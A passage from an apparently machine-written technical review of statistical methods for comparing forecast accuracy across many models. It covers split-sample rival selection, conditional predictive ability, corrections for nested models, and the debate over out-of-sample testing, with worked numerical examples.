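Statisticians studying the same problem outside forecasting look for the index of the smallest mean, which here identifies the model with the lowest expected loss. They usually aim for pointwise coverage, so they don't need to correct for the number of benchmarks. The test of each model must still account for the possibility that its best-performing rival did well by chance.

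In 2024, Zhang, Lee and Lei proposed comparing a model's loss with a weighted average of its rivals' losses instead of picking a single rival. For each date, a rival's weight is proportional to exp(−λL), where L is its average loss on the other dates. With λ = 20 and average losses of 1.00, 1.05 and 2.00, the weights are 73%, 27% and practically zero. The researcher then tests whether the model's loss is significantly higher than the weighted average.

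If λ is too large, removing a single date can shift nearly all the weight from one rival to another, and the normal approximation fails. If it is too small, poor rivals keep some weight and make the tested model look better. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) therefore estimates how much the weighted loss changes when a different observation is left out, and chooses the largest λ that keeps this change small. The original theory also assumes that no model's losses are almost a combination of the others'. *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out that this assumption can fail when the models are highly correlated, for example when they are versions of one regression with slightly different settings.

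Kim and Ramdas avoid both problems by splitting the data. To test model r, they use one half to choose its strongest-looking rival and the other half to run an ordinary one-sided t-test of r against that rival alone. The critical value at the 5% level is 1.645 however many models there are. If r is one of the best models, no rival has a lower expected loss, so a bad choice of rival can reduce power but can't cause a false rejection.

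The choice of rival can also depend on whether the loss differences are studentised. Suppose r has an average loss of 1.20 in the selection half. One rival averages 1.00, and its difference from r has a standard error of 0.07. Another averages 0.90, but its difference from r has a standard error of 0.92. A researcher who picks the lowest average loss takes the second rival, whose t-statistic is about 0.3, and will probably learn nothing. If she picks the largest t-statistic, she takes the first, at about 2.9.

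Kim and Ramdas compared these choices in the designs with 100 models and 1,000 observations where the model confidence set was earlier weakest and strongest. The table gives results for correlated losses, with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring models in the list. Each entry is how often a method removed one particular inferior model at the 5% level.

| Expected losses | Rival with lowest loss | Rival with largest t | Largest t, averaged over ten splits | Weighted rivals | Model confidence set |
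|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model 0, all others 0.1 | 50.1% | 93.1% | 98.8% | 18.1% | 0.8% |
| Best model 0.1, inferior model 0.2, others up to 1.0 | 67.9% | 93.2% | 99.4% | 68.6% | 14.0% |
| Three best models 0, inferior model 0.05, others 10 | 42.6% | 47.7% | 69.7% | 78.6% | 64.6% |

The weighted method has the highest power in the last row, but it wrongly removed a best model 6.7% of the time there. In other simulations, its excess false rejections did not shrink as the sample grew. The split-sample tests wrongly removed a best model at most 5.2% of the time in the designs in the table. They are also fast. With 100 models, one took about 0.01 seconds, while the model confidence set with 5,000 bootstrap samples took 633 seconds.

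In theory, the difficulty of excluding an inferior model depends on how many models are nearly as good as the best, not on the total number. Kim and Ramdas proved that the smallest gap their test can detect grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of near-best models, and that no valid test can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

They also have a version that covers all the best models at once. It first screens the models at a very strict level, then divides α by the number of survivors instead of the number of candidates. If α is 5% and four of 100 models survive, the final test of each uses a 1.25% level instead of 0.05%.

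The main obstacle for forecasters is that the theory assumes independent observations. Forecast losses are often autocorrelated, and a random split would put neighbouring dates in different halves. The half used to choose the rival would then not be independent of the half used for the test.

### In which states a benchmark loses

A benchmark can be the most accurate forecast on average and still be less accurate than a rival on turbulent days, when accuracy matters most. Suppose a year has 200 calm trading days and 50 turbulent ones, and the rival's average loss is 0.1 higher than the benchmark's on calm days and 0.3 lower on turbulent days. The benchmark's average loss over the whole year is 0.02 lower, so Hansen's statistic is zero and his test can't reject. If the daily loss differentials have a standard deviation of 1, the rival's t-statistic on the turbulent days is 2.1, which exceeds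 1.95, the 5% critical value for a search over two independent states.

Li, Liao and Quaedvlieg turned this idea into a test of conditional superior predictive ability in 2022. Their null hypothesis is that the benchmark's expected loss is no higher than any rival's in any state, where the state is a variable observed before the forecast, such as recent volatility. They regress each loss differential on flexible functions of the state variable, rather than dividing the days into two groups. This gives a curve of expected differences for each rival, with a standard error at every point. They then find the most statistically significant advantage that any rival has over the benchmark at any point on the curves, and compare it with a critical value that accounts for the whole search. They applied the test to forecasts of volatility and inflation.

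Inverting the test gives a confidence set for the method that is best in every state. The set can be empty if no such method exists. The 2025 paper on the conditional method confidence set instead applies the elimination procedure to particular economic regimes. In both approaches, the researcher also has to choose the state variable before looking at the results.

### Models that contain one another

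All these methods need loss differentials that vary. The differentials may not vary if one forecasting model is nested in the other, meaning that the smaller model is the larger one with some coefficients set to zero. If the extra predictors were useless and the parameters were known, the two models would make identical forecasts, every loss differential would be zero, and the Diebold–Mariano statistic would be zero divided by zero. In practice the parameters are estimated, so the statistic reflects only estimation error, and the usual normal limit need not hold. The same problem arises with overlapping models, which have different predictors but share all those that matter.

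Corradi and Distaso explain that the reality check needs only one rival that is not nested with the benchmark. Hansen's test divides by each rival's standard error, so it can't include any rival nested with the benchmark. The model confidence set divides by the standard error of every pair, so no two models in the comparison may be nested.

Hansen and Timmermann, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, worked out the distribution for nested regressions whose parameters the researcher re-estimates at every date on all the past data. Suppose there is one useless extra predictor, the error variance is constant, and a share ρ of the sample precedes the first forecast. The total squared error of the small model minus that of the large one, in units of the error variance, then behaves like

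√(1 − ρ) × (Z₁² − Z₂²) + log ρ,

where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables. With ρ = 0.5, the average is −0.69, and the small model has the lower total error about 79% of the time. A test that uses normal critical values will therefore seldom find in favour of a larger model, even one that is slightly better.

Hubrich and West (2008), in *Forecast Evaluation of Small Nested Model Sets*, built a test for a small benchmark nested in several larger models. It uses a correction that Todd Clark and Kenneth West had developed for a single pair. If e is the small model's error and the larger model's forecast is higher by δ, then the larger model's error is e − δ, and the difference in squared errors is

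e² − (e − δ)² = 2eδ − δ².

When the extra predictors are useless, δ is only estimation noise. The term 2eδ averages to zero because nothing known beforehand predicts e, but −δ² always makes the larger model look less accurate. The correction adds δ² back. Hubrich and West compute a t-statistic from the corrected differences for each larger model and take the largest. The critical value comes from simulated normal variables with the same correlations as the t-statistics. With two larger models, the 10% critical value is 1.63 if the t-statistics are independent and 1.28 if they are perfectly correlated.

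In their simulations of one-step forecasts, this test rejected a true null slightly too rarely. White's reality check rejected it somewhat too rarely, and far too rarely in small samples. A chi-squared test on uncorrected differences rejected it too often. The corrected maximum also had the best power.

However, the correction changes the question. If 2eδ averages 0.10 and δ² averages 0.15, the corrected difference is positive even though the larger model's actual forecasts were worse by 0.05. A rejection shows that the extra predictors have some value in principle, but not that they improve the forecasts the researcher can make with her data.

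Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, deal with the zero variance in a different way, by adding artificial noise. With the earlier notation, their single-step test for two models uses

(√n × average of d + η × √n × average of ε) / √(σ̂² + η² × average of ε²),

where the ε are random draws from a standard normal distribution and η is a small number that shrinks as the sample grows. When the models really differ, σ̂ is much larger than η, and the noise hardly matters. When they overlap and σ̂ collapses towards zero, the noise takes over, and the statistic is still approximately standard normal. The researcher needn't decide beforehand which case applies. A rule based on the data sets η by weighing the power lost when the models differ against the false rejections when they overlap.

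To compare a benchmark with many rivals, the procedure adds separate noise to each comparison, screens out clearly poor rivals and finds the critical value with a block bootstrap. In the simulations for two models, the ordinary Diebold–Mariano test rejected a true null too rarely with overlapping models and too often with distinct ones, while the new test's rejection rate stayed close to the nominal level. The version for many rivals had similar power to Hansen's test and controlled false rejections better. Applied to US government bonds, it gave evidence that macroeconomic data improve forecasts of returns.

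However, two researchers with the same data and the same η can reach different conclusions in a borderline case because their random draws differ. This test and Hubrich and West's also both need a benchmark, so neither gives a model confidence set for nested models.

### The objection to testing out of sample

Some econometricians doubt that a forecaster should run these tests at all. Hansen and Timmermann object that they waste data. They showed that, for nested regressions, the out-of-sample statistic nearly equals the Wald statistic from the whole sample minus the Wald statistic from the data before the first forecast, plus a constant. A Wald statistic is used to test in-sample whether the larger model's extra coefficients are zero. With one extra predictor and constant error variance, it is the squared t-statistic. In simulations with 200 observations, the correlation between the out-of-sample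 statistic and this approximation was between 0.93 and 0.98.

Suppose an extra predictor has a t-statistic of 2.5 in the whole sample and 2.2 in the first half. The in-sample test rejects with a p-value of about 0.01. The out-of-sample statistic subtracts the evidence from the first half, so it is roughly 6.25 − 4.84 − 0.69, or 0.72, well below its 5% critical value of about 1.57. The out-of-sample test loses more power as the initial window gets longer. Starting the forecasts after 75% of the sample instead of 25% loses as much power as discarding 42% of the data.

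Kunst (2003), in *Testing for Relative Predictive Accuracy*, objected that the tests address the wrong question. A forecaster has to choose a model, and using a more complicated one often has little downside, so there is no reason to protect the simple model with a 5% significance level. It is also implausible from the start that two different models are exactly equally accurate. If a flat prior is reasonable and the t-statistic is 1.2, the difference is insignificant, but the model with the lower loss still has an 88% chance of being better. Kunst compared the extra test to checking whether a difference in the Akaike information criterion is significant, though that standard tool for choosing models already penalizes complexity.

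His simulations gave more mixed results than his argument suggested. The simulated series had an autoregressive part, which carries over past values, and a moving-average part, which carries over past shocks. With ten forecasts per series, the Diebold–Mariano test left the choice between a purely autoregressive and a purely moving-average model undecided in about 90% of cases. Even so, keeping the autoregressive model unless a rival was significantly better generally gave a more accurate next forecast than choosing the model with the lowest recent error. The test helped because the autoregressive model happened to be a robust default. The information criterion gave the best forecasts when the autoregressive part was strong.

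Much of the reply to the first objection comes from Hansen and Timmermann themselves. An in-sample test checks whether a coefficient is zero, but a forecaster may want to know which method forecasts best given the estimation error it has in practice. A predictor with a real but small effect can rightly lose that comparison. Many forecasts, such as surveys, have no coefficients to test. Out-of-sample comparisons also make it harder, though not impossible, for a search through many models to produce spurious results.

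The reply has a technical difficulty. The usual way to test methods as they are used, which Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White proposed in 2006, keeps the estimation window short and fixed so that estimation error never disappears. Corradi and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Yinchu Zhu and Allan Timmermann that the null hypothesis of equal accuracy can't hold under this scheme without restrictive assumptions about how long dependence in the data lasts.

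The objection about wasted data is therefore strongest for nested regressions, when the researcher wants to know whether a predictor matters and should use the whole sample. When she is choosing between finished forecasts, the out-of-sample record is the relevant evidence, and Kunst's point applies to how she uses it. If switching is easy, she can use the forecast with the lowest loss without waiting for significance. A test is more useful when switching is difficult or when she has searched through many models.
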